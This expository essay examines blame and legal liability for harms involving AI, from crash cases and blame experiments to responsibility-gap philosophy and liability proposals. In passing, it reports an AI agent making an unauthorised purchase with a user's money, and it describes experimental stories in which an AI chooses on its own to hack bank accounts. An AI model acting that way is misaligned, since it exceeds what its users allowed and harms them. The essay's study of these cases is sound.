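Human overseers need enough time to review each case. A nurse with 400 drafts a shift has too little, and the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green making the same complaint about reviewers of Gmail account bans, who "have many cases to review". Overseers also need accurate information, which the operators at Three Mile Island lacked because their instruments misled them. They need to keep their skills in use, which the pilots of Flight 447 had not done. Finally, they need the authority to stop the system, in practice as well as on paper. A nurse who can reject any draft but gets a warning from the manager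 for falling behind does not have that authority in practice.

Vasquez had all four, at least when it mattered, but her job was not one that a person could keep doing well. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also left the Volvo's automatic braking on. Uber made these changes easily, which is a good argument that it should have made them earlier. Anyone who sets up human oversight owes the overseer similar support, and an employer that provides it has a much stronger case for blaming an employee who still watches television on the job.

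### The invented books and the house in Katy

The concept can also protect people who don't deserve it. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer supplement with a reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list attributed the invented books to real authors, including Isabel Allende. A freelancer had produced the list with an AI system and had not checked it. He publicly took full responsibility, and King Features, the syndicate that had supplied the supplement, stopped working with him.

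He was the nearest human and took the blame, but the technology had not limited his control. He did not have to take over from it within two seconds, and he could have looked up all 15 titles in perhaps a quarter of an hour. He chose to use the tool and to submit its output. That is ordinary carelessness, much like that of the lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings.

King Features and the *Sun-Times* shared the blame with the freelancer. King Features sold the supplement and the newspaper printed it, and neither noticed that most of the books were imaginary. The *Sun-Times* said at first that its newsroom had not created or approved the section. That explains the mistake but doesn't excuse it, because readers had bought a paper with the *Sun-Times* name on the front. Editors are supposed to catch a freelancer's errors, whoever or whatever caused them, so the publishers' lapse would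 have been a failure without AI too.

The second case is a fatal crash in Katy, Texas. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street and went through the wall of a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police that the car had been driving itself. The car had Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is more capable than the Autopilot system in *Benavides* but also requires the driver's constant attention. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the car's data indicated that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 miles per hour in a 30 mph zone.

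If this preliminary finding holds, the driver was not a moral crumple zone. The concept requires that the machine, or the people behind it, had much of the control, and here the driver would have taken it back by pressing the pedal. The early story also reversed the pattern in Elish's examples, since the driver blamed the technology and the car's data pointed to him. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports that investigators found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid", and that he had used the system earlier in his delivery shift without trouble.

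The driver, however, says he passed out. According to court documents cited by ABC7 Chicago, tests found no seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. If he was unconscious, he would be hard to blame, and the important question would be whether a car should respond to a fully pressed accelerator on a street that ends at a house. Avila's family has sued both the driver and Tesla, claiming, according to ABC13 Houston's *Crash victim's family files lawsuit against Tesla, driver* (2026), that the company was at least partly responsible. That claim can survive the finding about the pedal, as the one in *Benavides* did, but the family would need to show a defect that mattered even with the accelerator fully pressed.

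Elish's argument applies better to another federal investigation of the same system. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) reports that the highway safety regulator is examining crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility, and that the investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. A driver in one of those crashes was relying on a warning that never came, but would still be responsible under the rule that drivers must always be ready to take over.

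## Experiments on blame in human–AI teams

Psychologists have tested public judgments of blame more directly than Elish did. They give participants a short story in which a person and a machine cause harm together, then ask how much each is to blame.

### Drivers and their automated cars

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cars with two drivers, one who steered and one who watched and could take over. In some cars a person steered and software watched, and in others the roles were reversed, as with Tesla's Autopilot. For comparison, some cars had two human drivers or two machines. A pedestrian died in every story, and participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death.

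In one story, the driver who was steering held a safe course and the one watching swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the one who swerved, and it hardly mattered whether that was a person or a machine. In the other story, the driver who was steering headed for the pedestrian and the one watching did nothing, so both made a mistake. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an early version of the paper, gives the averages from the first study, conducted in 2017 with 786 Americans. When the software steered and the person watched, the person averaged 73 points and the software 57. When the person steered, the person averaged 78 and the software 53.

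Participants rated two people sharing a car about 74 each, so having a machine as a partner barely changed the human's rating. They rated two machines sharing a car about 68 each. The gap arose mainly because participants blamed a machine less when there was also a human to blame.

The gap was smaller in later studies. People got about 17 points more blame than machines in the first two studies and about 11 more in the fourth, which presented the stories as realistic newspaper articles. In the fifth, which showed such articles to a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was 2.6 points. Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too lenient with carmakers and suggest that federal safety standards may have to compensate. The 2.6-point gap is weak support for that prediction, and the jury in *Benavides* was not lenient with Tesla.

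### A loan officer and an AI system

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 participants in total. Each participant read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank, made up of either two employees or an employee and an AI system. An internal investigation found the team responsible for a mistake, but the story did not reveal which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the employee. In some versions, they imagined being that employee.

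| Experiment and mistake | Whose share | With an AI | With a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people): discriminatory lending | Participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 (602 people): falsified client records | Another employee's | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | Another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 (296 people): loans clients could not repay | Participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 (601 people): discriminatory lending | Participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 |
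| 4: discriminatory lending | Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |

The paper's summary of the four experiments gives 65.6 for the falsified records, but its regression results fit the 64.6 reported in its text.

Participants rated an employee working with an AI system 7 to 13 points more responsible than one working with a colleague. As people usually do, they held themselves less responsible than they held others, but an AI partner raised both ratings. In the first experiment, participants with an AI partner still assigned themselves less than half of the responsibility, though more than they would have with a colleague.

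The averages also don't show how much participants disagreed. In the story about falsified records, answers varied more for the team with an AI (a standard deviation of 23 points) than for the two employees (11 points). Some participants probably blamed mostly the employee while others blamed mostly the AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, meaning how freely each member seemed to choose its actions. In the second experiment, participants compared the two members' autonomy on a similar slider. The employee scored about 70 when paired with an AI and 53 when paired with a colleague. This difference statistically accounted for less than half of the average effect (5.3 of 12.2 points). Participants rated autonomy after responsibility, so some may have chosen an autonomy rating that justified the blame they had already assigned.

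Two other explanations had less support. An AI partner did not significantly threaten participants' sense of their own worth. Participants thought the AI had less of a mind than a colleague, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility.

The researchers did not preregister the experiments by publicly committing to their predictions and analyses in advance. The effect appeared in all four experiments, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but it is less clear whether it would appear in a real bank. Participants risked nothing by moving a slider towards "I am responsible", whereas a loan officer who says the same to an auditor may lose their job.

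### Who chose the crime

The bank stories left open who had done what. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, spelled it out and varied it. In their story, an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after talking to a user named Henry Brown. Participants in Britain and the United States rated the human and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100 for blame, for causing the loss and for how foreseeable it was to each. In three versions the AI did the hacking, and in two others the roles were swapped and a person did it. The average blame ratings were:

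| What happened | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hack and the AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The user mentions his political plans and the AI decides by itself to raise money by hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI orders the hack and a person carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money and a person chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

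Participants mostly blamed whoever had chosen the crime, except that a human who only followed the AI's order got more blame than the AI that gave it. Participants also judged people more harshly than AI systems for the same conduct. A person who carried out an order to hack got 87 points, while an AI that did so got 47. Carro and Lagnado think participants saw the AI as less free to refuse. The comparison is a little weaker than it looks, because the versions with the human and AI roles swapped went to a separate, older group recruited for a later study.

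Giving the AI still more freedom, by letting it choose the goal as well as the method, barely changed how much blame it received.

Using an AI to do wrong did not excuse the user who ordered the hack, which fits the blame half of the credit–blame asymmetry. None of these experiments tests the credit half, because none had participants judge who deserves credit when joint work goes well.

Another study added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer had discovered in testing that the AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it had skipped the tests. Participants treated both kinds of developer alike. They judged the developer about as much a cause as the user who had ordered the hack or the AI that had chosen to hack. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user, most clearly the user who had only asked for money, even though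 the story now also said that he had left the AI unsupervised. It barely changed the ratings of the AI.

The user's blame also fell when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Participants gave a user who had only asked for money 28 points of blame instead of 50, although he had done the same thing in both versions. They rated each party on a separate scale, so blaming one party more did not require blaming another less. A lawyer defending the nurse in the clinic case would therefore do well to describe every company and component behind the tool, not just "the AI".

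### Jurors who judge doctors

Courts in malpractice cases ask a narrower question, whether the doctor acted reasonably. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and whose patient was then harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) with 1,202 American laypeople, and added 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. The physicians represented the medical experts whom German courts appoint, whose opinions often decide such cases.

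The story concerned a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, and the doctor followed or overruled it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. Americans gave these average ratings:

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had advised the other dose |
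|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, and keeping to standard care raised it by 0.29. Doctors who rejected non-standard advice were rated about the same as those who accepted it, because the first group gained from giving standard care and the second from following the AI. German physicians were more lenient overall, and rated doctors who accepted the AI's advice at about 6 for either dose. German laypeople gave the AI less weight. These differences are small, and every group's average was above the middle of the scale. Under preregistered rules, the researchers excluded nearly half of the American participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks.

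According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors found radiologists who had agreed with the AI liable less often than those who had disagreed with it. The jurors also saw radiologists as less liable when told how often the AI made mistakes.

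In a follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested whether the radiologist's own care mattered. They had 282 mock jurors read about a similar case. About three-quarters sided against a radiologist who had read the scan once, compared with 53% (Radiology Business, *Medical malpractice and AI*) when the radiologist had read it twice. The radiologist missed the abnormality in both versions, so participants rewarded visible effort, not a better result. AJMC (2026) notes that a second reading may not help the radiologist if the AI missed the abnormality too.

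A co-author, Grayson Baird, told Radiology Business that such attitudes push radiologists to agree with the AI, because disagreeing will count against them if they are wrong. That would weaken human review as a safeguard, because reviewers are useful only if they are willing to overrule the AI.

### Why the results conflict

Carro and Lagnado list earlier studies with opposite findings. In some, people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, or held an AI system more responsible than the person working with it on everyday tasks. In another, set on a farm, people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision.

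Much of the disagreement comes from what participants are told about each party's conduct. When they know that the AI alone did something wrong, such as choosing to hack a bank, they readily blame it. When the human and the AI made the same mistake, they tend to blame the human more. When nobody knows who made the mistake, as in the loan team, participants have to guess, and they are more inclined to suspect the employee than if the employee's partner were human. The AI's role matters for the same reason, since an AI that only carries out orders seems less likely to have caused a mistake.

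The size of the harm explains less, at least over the range tested in these experiments. Nyilasy and colleagues found almost the same effect for falsified records as for wrong file numbers that made another team work some overtime. But both harms are far less serious than a death, which people may reason about differently.

The answer scale also affects the apparent findings. On a single slider, any blame that participants take from the AI goes to the person. Awad and colleagues used separate scales, and participants gave the person watching the car almost the same rating whether that person was paired with software (73) or another human (74). Converted into shares of the total, these ratings give the person 56% of the blame when paired with software and 50% when paired with a human. A researcher using a slider could therefore report that automation increased human responsibility, while one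 using separate scales would report that the software received less blame than a human in the same role. Juries assign percentages, so the slider is closer to how they decide.

### Whether the blame is misplaced

An experiment can show that people in a moral crumple zone get too much blame only if it has a standard for how much they deserve, and most of these experiments have none. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as the neutral answer, because the story gave no reason to suspect either member of the team. But a participant could reasonably assume that a loan officer has a duty to question an AI's output, much as a nurse has to check a dose. In Awad's stories, the person and the software made the same mistake, but the person may deserve more blame because only the person could understand why it mattered.

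The answer is clearer in Carro and Lagnado's third story. The user had told the AI only about his political ambitions, yet he got 49 points of blame for a bank robbery that he had neither requested nor foreseen. That is well above what blameless parties usually get, but by less than it seems, because people use these scales loosely. In the early version of Awad's paper, occupants of fully automated cars got around 30 points for crashes in which they had no control, and makers of ordinary cars got 36 when a human driver failed to avoid a pedestrian.

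Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) come closest to testing Elish's claim in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They gave 250 licensed drivers a story in which a car drove itself well for a long time, then suddenly signalled the driver to take over. The driver failed to do so and the car crashed. Depending on the version of the story, the driver had been attentive before the signal, had chosen to use the car's entertainment system, or had drifted into thinking about dinner or a holiday. Participants rated how able the driver was to take control, then how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were.

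Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but did not hold them less responsible. They rated the driver's responsibility more than 50 points higher than the manufacturer's. Whether the driver had chosen the distraction also made little difference. Beckers and colleagues argue that a person's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the outcome, and conclude that the participants were unreasonable.

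That standard is too simple for the driver who was reading the news, because that driver caused the lack of control, much as a drunk driver does. It is much more convincing for the driver whose mind wandered, because supervising a reliable machine for long stretches makes people's minds wander. Participants treated the two almost alike, which is the best evidence in these experiments that people can assign blame without considering how much control a person had.

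Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants how hard such supervision is. The few participants who mentioned human limits in their explanations gave the driver less of the responsibility. A jury can hear expert evidence about those limits, and the nurse's lawyer would have good reason to call a witness to explain what happens to a person's attention over 400 drafts a shift.

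## When no one can be held responsible

Participants in the blame experiments nearly always found someone to blame. Some philosophers think that accidents involving AI will increasingly leave nobody who deserves blame, and they call this a responsibility gap. A liability gap exists when the law makes nobody pay for a harm or makes the wrong party pay.

Either gap can occur without the other. If an English hospital trust compensates a patient for an error that nobody could have prevented, there is still no one to blame. A developer whose careless update caused one in three of a tool's wrong doses deserves blame, but the injured patients could all lose in court because none can show that the update caused their own injury.

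### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely between different actions in light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operating manual passes it from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is.
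3. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither of them could predict. Its makers cannot read what a neural network has learned, and a machine that keeps learning in use changes after it leaves the factory.
4. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it has better information than they do or works too fast for them.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions, and holding the manufacturer or the operator responsible for them would be unjust.

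Matthias adds that giving up these machines is not realistic, so society has to deal with the gap. In one of his examples, an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will get close to the shortest average wait in the long run. But the system learns by trial and error, so it has to make mistakes along the way.

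The third step fits this elevator better than it fits the clinic's tool. A language model usually stays the same between releases, so the vendor can test the version nurses will use. But the vendor cannot test the model on every possible patient, and nobody can find its errors by reading its parameters.

The argument also requires too much foresight. Matthias says that a statistic, such as 97% of elevators running close to their best performance, does not help settle responsibility because it does not guarantee that a particular error won't happen. Yet people deserve blame for taking risks that they know only as statistics. Drivers who text are to blame when they hit someone, even though they didn't know on which trip it would happen. A vendor that expects ten tenfold errors in every million drafts cannot predict which drafts will contain them, but it can decide whether to release the tool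 without an automatic check.

The tenfold overdose is therefore not a responsibility gap. Matthias similarly accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without advertising their dangers. The remaining cases are errors by machines that people were right to build, release and use, such as the personalised dose that was 15% too high and that no nurse or doctor could have questioned.

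Cases in which no one can be held responsible existed before AI. Matthias describes a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society spreads the cost through taxes or insurance. His argument is more convincing as a prediction that such cases will become common than as the discovery of a new kind of case.

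### Whether there is a gap at all

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that such a gap exists. Danaher (2022) summarises the reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If people can trace a machine's action back to a responsible human, there is no gap. If they cannot, it would not be fitting to blame anyone, so the demand for someone to blame is a mistake. On this view, a patient who insists that somebody must be guilty of the 15% error makes the same mistake as a farmer who looks for someone to blame for hail.

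The reply is right that blame needs a suitable target, and that wanting someone to blame does not make anyone a suitable target. But the comparison with hail is limited, because a vendor chose to sell the dosing tool, a clinic chose to buy it, and both profited. A patient can reasonably expect something from them, even if blame is not appropriate.

*Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that people hold each other responsible all the time despite gaps in knowledge and control, but objects that he does not explain what justifies this. It argues, drawing on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, that holding people responsible helps to make them more responsible. That is a good reason to question a vendor closely after an accident, but not to blame one that did everything it should have, because there is nothing for the blame to improve.

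Other philosophers look for a responsible human earlier in the chain of decisions. According to Danaher, Sven Nyholm argues that people who direct a machine, like people who direct subordinates, can be responsible for what it does without controlling each action. This argument covers a firm that gives an AI agent a vague goal and access to its accounts, but not the 15% error. When a manager has chosen, trained and supervised an employee well, few people would blame the manager for a mistake that nobody could have caught.

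### Many hands

Some writers think that AI only worsens the old "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can say who is responsible for it. *Uncovering the gap* argues that supposed gaps in individual responsibility either reduce to this problem or force us to accept that a group can be responsible as a group.

*No One to Blame* (2026), an interview study, quotes a practitioner who said that in ordinary software "it is clear that line 300 in a specific file caused the problem", but that AI systems are probabilistic and their faults can rarely be traced so precisely. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* says that when many AI agents interact to reach a collective result, they create a many-hands problem of their own, and an agent may commit a crime for which no person is responsible.

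When many people contribute to a harm, responsibility can be hard to assign for two reasons. Sometimes one person was at fault but is hard to identify among the others, a problem that better records could solve. In other cases, a data firm, a developer, a vendor and a clinic each make a small, defensible choice, and the choices together are dangerous. Better records would only show that no single choice was bad. The usual remedy in these cases is to make one organisation responsible for how the parts fit together, as aircraft makers are for engines they buy from other companies.

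### Too many responsible people

In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener argues, contrary to Matthias, that AI accidents have too many responsible people. He understands responsibility as answerability, the duty to explain one's conduct to those it harmed. In his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

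The idea rests on a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but people would find him callous if he said the death had nothing to do with him. The parents can demand that he tell them what happened and assure them that he took care. He may only need to answer that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control.

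Kiener then considers a self-driving car. Carol wrote its software, which speeds up when the sensors detect a clear road and sometimes mistakes a short gap in fog for one. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for all of it, because a person's answerability does not shrink as more people contribute. On this view, the only contributors who are not answerable are those whose part never came into operation, such as the designer of a faulty backup system that the car did not use.

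By this test the nurse, the clinic, the vendor and the developer are all answerable for the 15% error, along with many of their staff. Kiener sees a new dilemma here, because holding all of them answerable is impractical and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

The second half of the dilemma is weaker than the first. A patient has a reason to start with the clinic, which treated the patient and can ask the vendor questions that the patient cannot. Kiener himself allows that people who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be right to approach them first.

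A harder objection is that someone can owe an explanation without deserving blame, so a gap in blame remains. Kiener replies that it is unclear why anyone would still need blame once there is a fair practice of demanding answers, unless the answers reveal a fault. This seems right for the 15% error. The patient needs to know what happened, whether it will happen again, and who will pay, and blaming a careful nurse would answer none of these questions. But answerability doesn't settle who pays, because several people can each owe the whole explanation, while the cost still has to be divided.

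### Choosing to be responsible

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that people could fill the gap by volunteering to take responsibility. For autonomous weapons, they suggested "blank check" responsibility, under which a commander must agree, as a condition of the post, to accept blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do. They compared this to a patient accepting the risks of an operation by consenting to it, and to anyone taking on new duties with a new job.

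Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, replies that blame requires fault. If the commander was at fault, blame is already appropriate without the promise. Otherwise, the promise cannot make it appropriate, just as people cannot make themselves deserve hatred by announcing that they do. The criminal law does punish some conduct without fault, but mostly minor regulatory offences that carry little stigma, unlike killing people who are trying to surrender.

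Kiener defends a more limited version, in which people can make themselves answerable for a harm by declaring that they are, before or after it happens. This avoids his own objection because people can answer for a harm without being guilty of it. It also helps when too many people are responsible, since it is not unjust to turn first to those who volunteered.

A promise can oblige someone to explain a harm or pay for it, but it can't make them guilty. A vendor that promises to compensate any patient its tool injures owes the money whether or not it was careless. When the freelancer behind the newspaper's list of invented books publicly took full responsibility, he was only admitting blame he already deserved for being careless. The weakness of the proposal is that the companies with the most to lose are the least likely to volunteer, so an institution or a legislature would have to make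 the promise a condition of using the system.

Danaher is unusual in welcoming some responsibility gaps. He has in mind choices that are wrong whichever way they go, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Whoever decides has to live with having let someone die. Letting a machine decide could spare people that burden, provided they accept that no one is responsible for the result. He claims only that this is sometimes a good trade. Even then, somebody has to choose the machine's rule for allocating ventilators, so much of the responsibility would pass to them. The argument doesn't apply to the overdose, because not every dose would have been wrong.

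### Four kinds of liability gap

Even when nobody deserves blame for a harm, a court still has to decide whether the injured person bears the loss. In *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) distinguish four kinds of liability gap, which they define as a mismatch between legal liability and moral responsibility. An uncompensated injury is therefore not always a gap. If lightning strikes someone in an open field, nobody is liable, and most people would think that is right.

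In one kind of case, nobody is liable. In one hypothetical example, a self-learning drone avoids a passenger aircraft by crashing, and injures a person on the ground. The operator could not influence the manoeuvre, and the drone did what its manufacturer had designed it to do. Whether anyone is liable for the injury depends on the country. German aviation law makes the keeper of an aircraft, including a drone, liable for injuries on the ground even if the keeper is not at fault. The 15% overdose is a better example for the United States, because negligence and product liability claims would both probably fail there.

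In another kind of case, the law makes the wrong party liable, often the person closest to the machine, as in a moral crumple zone. Under present law, this happens to employees less often than one might expect, because the employer usually pays for a mistake by, for example, a nurse. It happens more often through contracts. In the earlier example, a cap on the vendor's liability left the clinic to pay $776,000 of a $1,000,000 loss, though it was only half at fault. A self-employed doctor has no employer to cover such a loss.

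The third kind arises when several parties could be liable and each escapes by blaming the others. Juries can usually prevent this by dividing the fault if every party is in the same lawsuit, but it is more likely when the victim sues them one at a time. Suppose that the illustrator whose cartoon fox ended up on a cereal box loses against the designer because the court accepts that the AI company made the copy. The company was not part of that case, so the finding does not bind it, and it could persuade a second court that the designer made the copy. Suing both together avoids this problem but costs more, and Custers and colleagues warn that the cost of suing ten parties instead of one could keep victims from getting compensation.

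The fourth kind of gap arises when several legal systems compete. A developer may comply with the law of the country where it works and be out of reach of the courts where the harm occurs. Getty had a version of this problem when it could not show that Stable Diffusion's training took place in the United Kingdom. Lawmakers can prevent such gaps by naming one party as liable in advance. In international aviation, a treaty lets injured passengers claim compensation from the airline, which can then pursue whoever caused the accident. Airlines rarely do, because lawsuits are expensive and would upset their dealings with suppliers, but the passenger is paid either way.

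### Five proposals, applied to one overdose

Take the 15% overdose again, and assume that everyone involved took reasonable care. Five common proposals would lead to different results for the patient.

| Proposal | Who would pay the patient | What the patient would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the burden of proof | Any party that cannot clear itself | That the tool's dose caused the injury |
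| Enterprise liability | The companies that make and deploy the tool | That the injury arose from using the tool |
| No-fault fund | Everyone who pays into the fund | That the fund covers this kind of injury |
| Required insurance, with no other change | Nobody, since insurers pay only if their customer is liable | Carelessness or a defect |
| Legal personhood for AI | The tool, up to whatever it owns | Whatever would count as a wrong by software |

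### Shifting the burden of proof

Custers and colleagues propose that everyone involved in developing, deploying and using a complex technology should be liable unless they can prove that they had no control. Each would pay in proportion to their influence. They also want the law to recognise partial duties. For example, a nurse who notices that a tool misplaces decimal points would have to report it, but would not be responsible for fixing it.

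This would give companies a strong reason to keep records, because a company with no logs could not clear itself. It would also help when parties blame each other, since blaming someone else would no longer be a defence. The main objection is that almost everyone who works with a system has some control over it. A small firm that labelled some of the training data would be liable in principle for every injury the model caused, and might spend more proving how little influence it had than it earned from the work. The authors concede that their approach could discourage innovation.

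The European Union considered a milder version, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have shifted only part of the burden of proof, although Custers and colleagues, writing while it was still under discussion, say that it reversed the burden. Victims would still have had to show that the defendant breached a duty of care. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI system's output, the court would have presumed that it did, unless the defendant proved otherwise.

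In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it completed the withdrawal later that year. The withdrawal has only a modest effect on people with physical injuries, because the new Product Liability Directive contains its own presumptions and does not require fault. People with purely financial losses are worse off, because their claims depend on each member state's negligence law, which may not help them prove how a careless decision inside a company led to a particular output. The withdrawn proposal would not have helped the patient with the 15% overdose, since nobody broke a duty of care.

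### Enterprise liability

Kyle Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries that arise from using their AI systems, whether or not anyone was at fault. He argues that this makes sense under three conditions:

- The company can prevent the injuries more cheaply than anyone else.
- Financial incentives do little to make consumers more careful. People misjudge risks, and health insurers do not charge more to customers who use risky AI products, so customers have no financial reason to avoid them.
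- The injuries that remain are of a kind that insurers can cover, so the company can include the cost in its price.

The cost would then reach customers through prices. Logue sketches a federal statute modelled on workers' compensation, under which an agency would decide claims and pay fixed benefits, including some for non-financial harm. Victims could no longer sue under state tort law for injuries the statute covers.

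Logue excludes AI that gives financial advice. When markets fall, many customers lose money at the same time and for the same reason, which no insurer can cover. A firm that had to refund every loss would be guaranteeing its customers' investments, so he would keep such firms under fault-based rules and duties of loyalty.

The proposal gives companies a reason to look for safeguards that do not exist yet. Suppose a vendor's tool injures 20 patients a year in ways that no known precaution would prevent, at an average loss of $100,000 each, and that research costing $500,000 a year would find a way to prevent eight of these injuries. Courts seldom call a company careless for failing to invent something, so under negligence law the research would not pay. Under enterprise liability it would save the vendor $800,000 a year. But if the statute covered only half of each patient's loss, as a fixed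 schedule might, the saving would fall to $400,000 and the research would again cost the vendor more than it saved.

One objection is that the rule could penalise the use of a tool that makes fewer errors than doctors. In the earlier example, doctors working alone misdiagnosed 100 patients in 10,000, 40 of them through carelessness, and an AI tool reduced the total to 50, none through carelessness. A hospital without the tool would owe compensation to 40 patients, but if it used the tool, 50 patients would be owed compensation. Logue's framework can answer this objection because it applies to any product or service that causes physical harm. If it covered doctors too, 100 patients would be owed compensation without the tool and 50 with it. But covering doctors would mean changing malpractice law as well as AI law.

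The strongest objection concerns the third condition. Logue treats physical injuries from AI as separate accidents whose costs insurers can spread, as they do with car crashes. But a faulty update to a dosing tool could injure patients on the same day in every clinic that uses the tool, and insurers have cited this risk as a reason for excluding AI from their policies. His argument is therefore stronger for a surgical robot that occasionally slips than for a language model that a thousand clinics share, unless the government or a very large insurer covers the worst losses.

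### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund also pays victims without establishing who was careless, but the money comes from a common pool. New Zealand has had one for accidents since 1974. Employers, workers, vehicle owners and taxpayers pay for it, and in return injured people generally cannot sue for compensation. A patient injured by an AI tool would claim in much the same way as one injured by a surgeon. In the United States, a tax on each vaccine dose pays for a programme that compensates people harmed by vaccines.

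*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares such funds with ordinary lawsuits and with immunity from them. One of its examples shows why a fund could suit AI agents. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards against unauthorised purchases. Few people would sue over $31, but a fund could refund thousands of such losses quickly. Haykel also points out that agents may do harm even when their designers have not been grossly careless.

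His "carrot" approach would give companies immunity from liability if they accept outside audits and disclose how they work. On its own, this would create gaps, since an audited company's customers would have no claim when something went wrong. The approach is easier to defend if a fund pays the people who can no longer sue.

The main objection to funds is that they weaken the incentive to take care. If every vendor pays the same levy per customer, careful vendors help pay for careless vendors' mistakes. A fund can charge more to companies with bad records, as New Zealand does with some employers, but a new vendor has no record to judge. Abolishing lawsuits would also remove the court orders that force companies to hand over internal documents. New Zealand partly makes up for this with an independent commissioner who investigates healthcare complaints, so patients can still get an explanation,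 though a separate body compensates them.

### Required insurance

Lawmakers could also require AI companies or their customers to carry liability insurance, as most countries do for drivers. The companies would pay the premiums and pass the cost on in their prices. The insurance would compensate victims when the liable party cannot pay. In the earlier example, a patient in a state with several liability lost the bankrupt vendor's $300,000 share, which compulsory insurance would have covered up to the policy's limit.

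Insurance alone does not compensate victims when nobody is liable. For self-driving cars, a 2018 British statute addresses this by requiring insurers to pay first. If an insured car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victims and can then claim from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victims do not have to work out whether the software, a sensor or the owner failed.

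Insurance encourages care only if insurers can tell safe customers from dangerous ones. They set car premiums using millions of past accidents, but they have little comparable data on dosing tools or AI agents. A vendor that pays the same premium whatever it does has less reason to be careful than one that fears bankruptcy. The most serious objection to mandatory insurance is that companies cannot buy cover that nobody will sell. Many insurers exclude AI, so a strict requirement could force small vendors to close while large developers covered their own losses.

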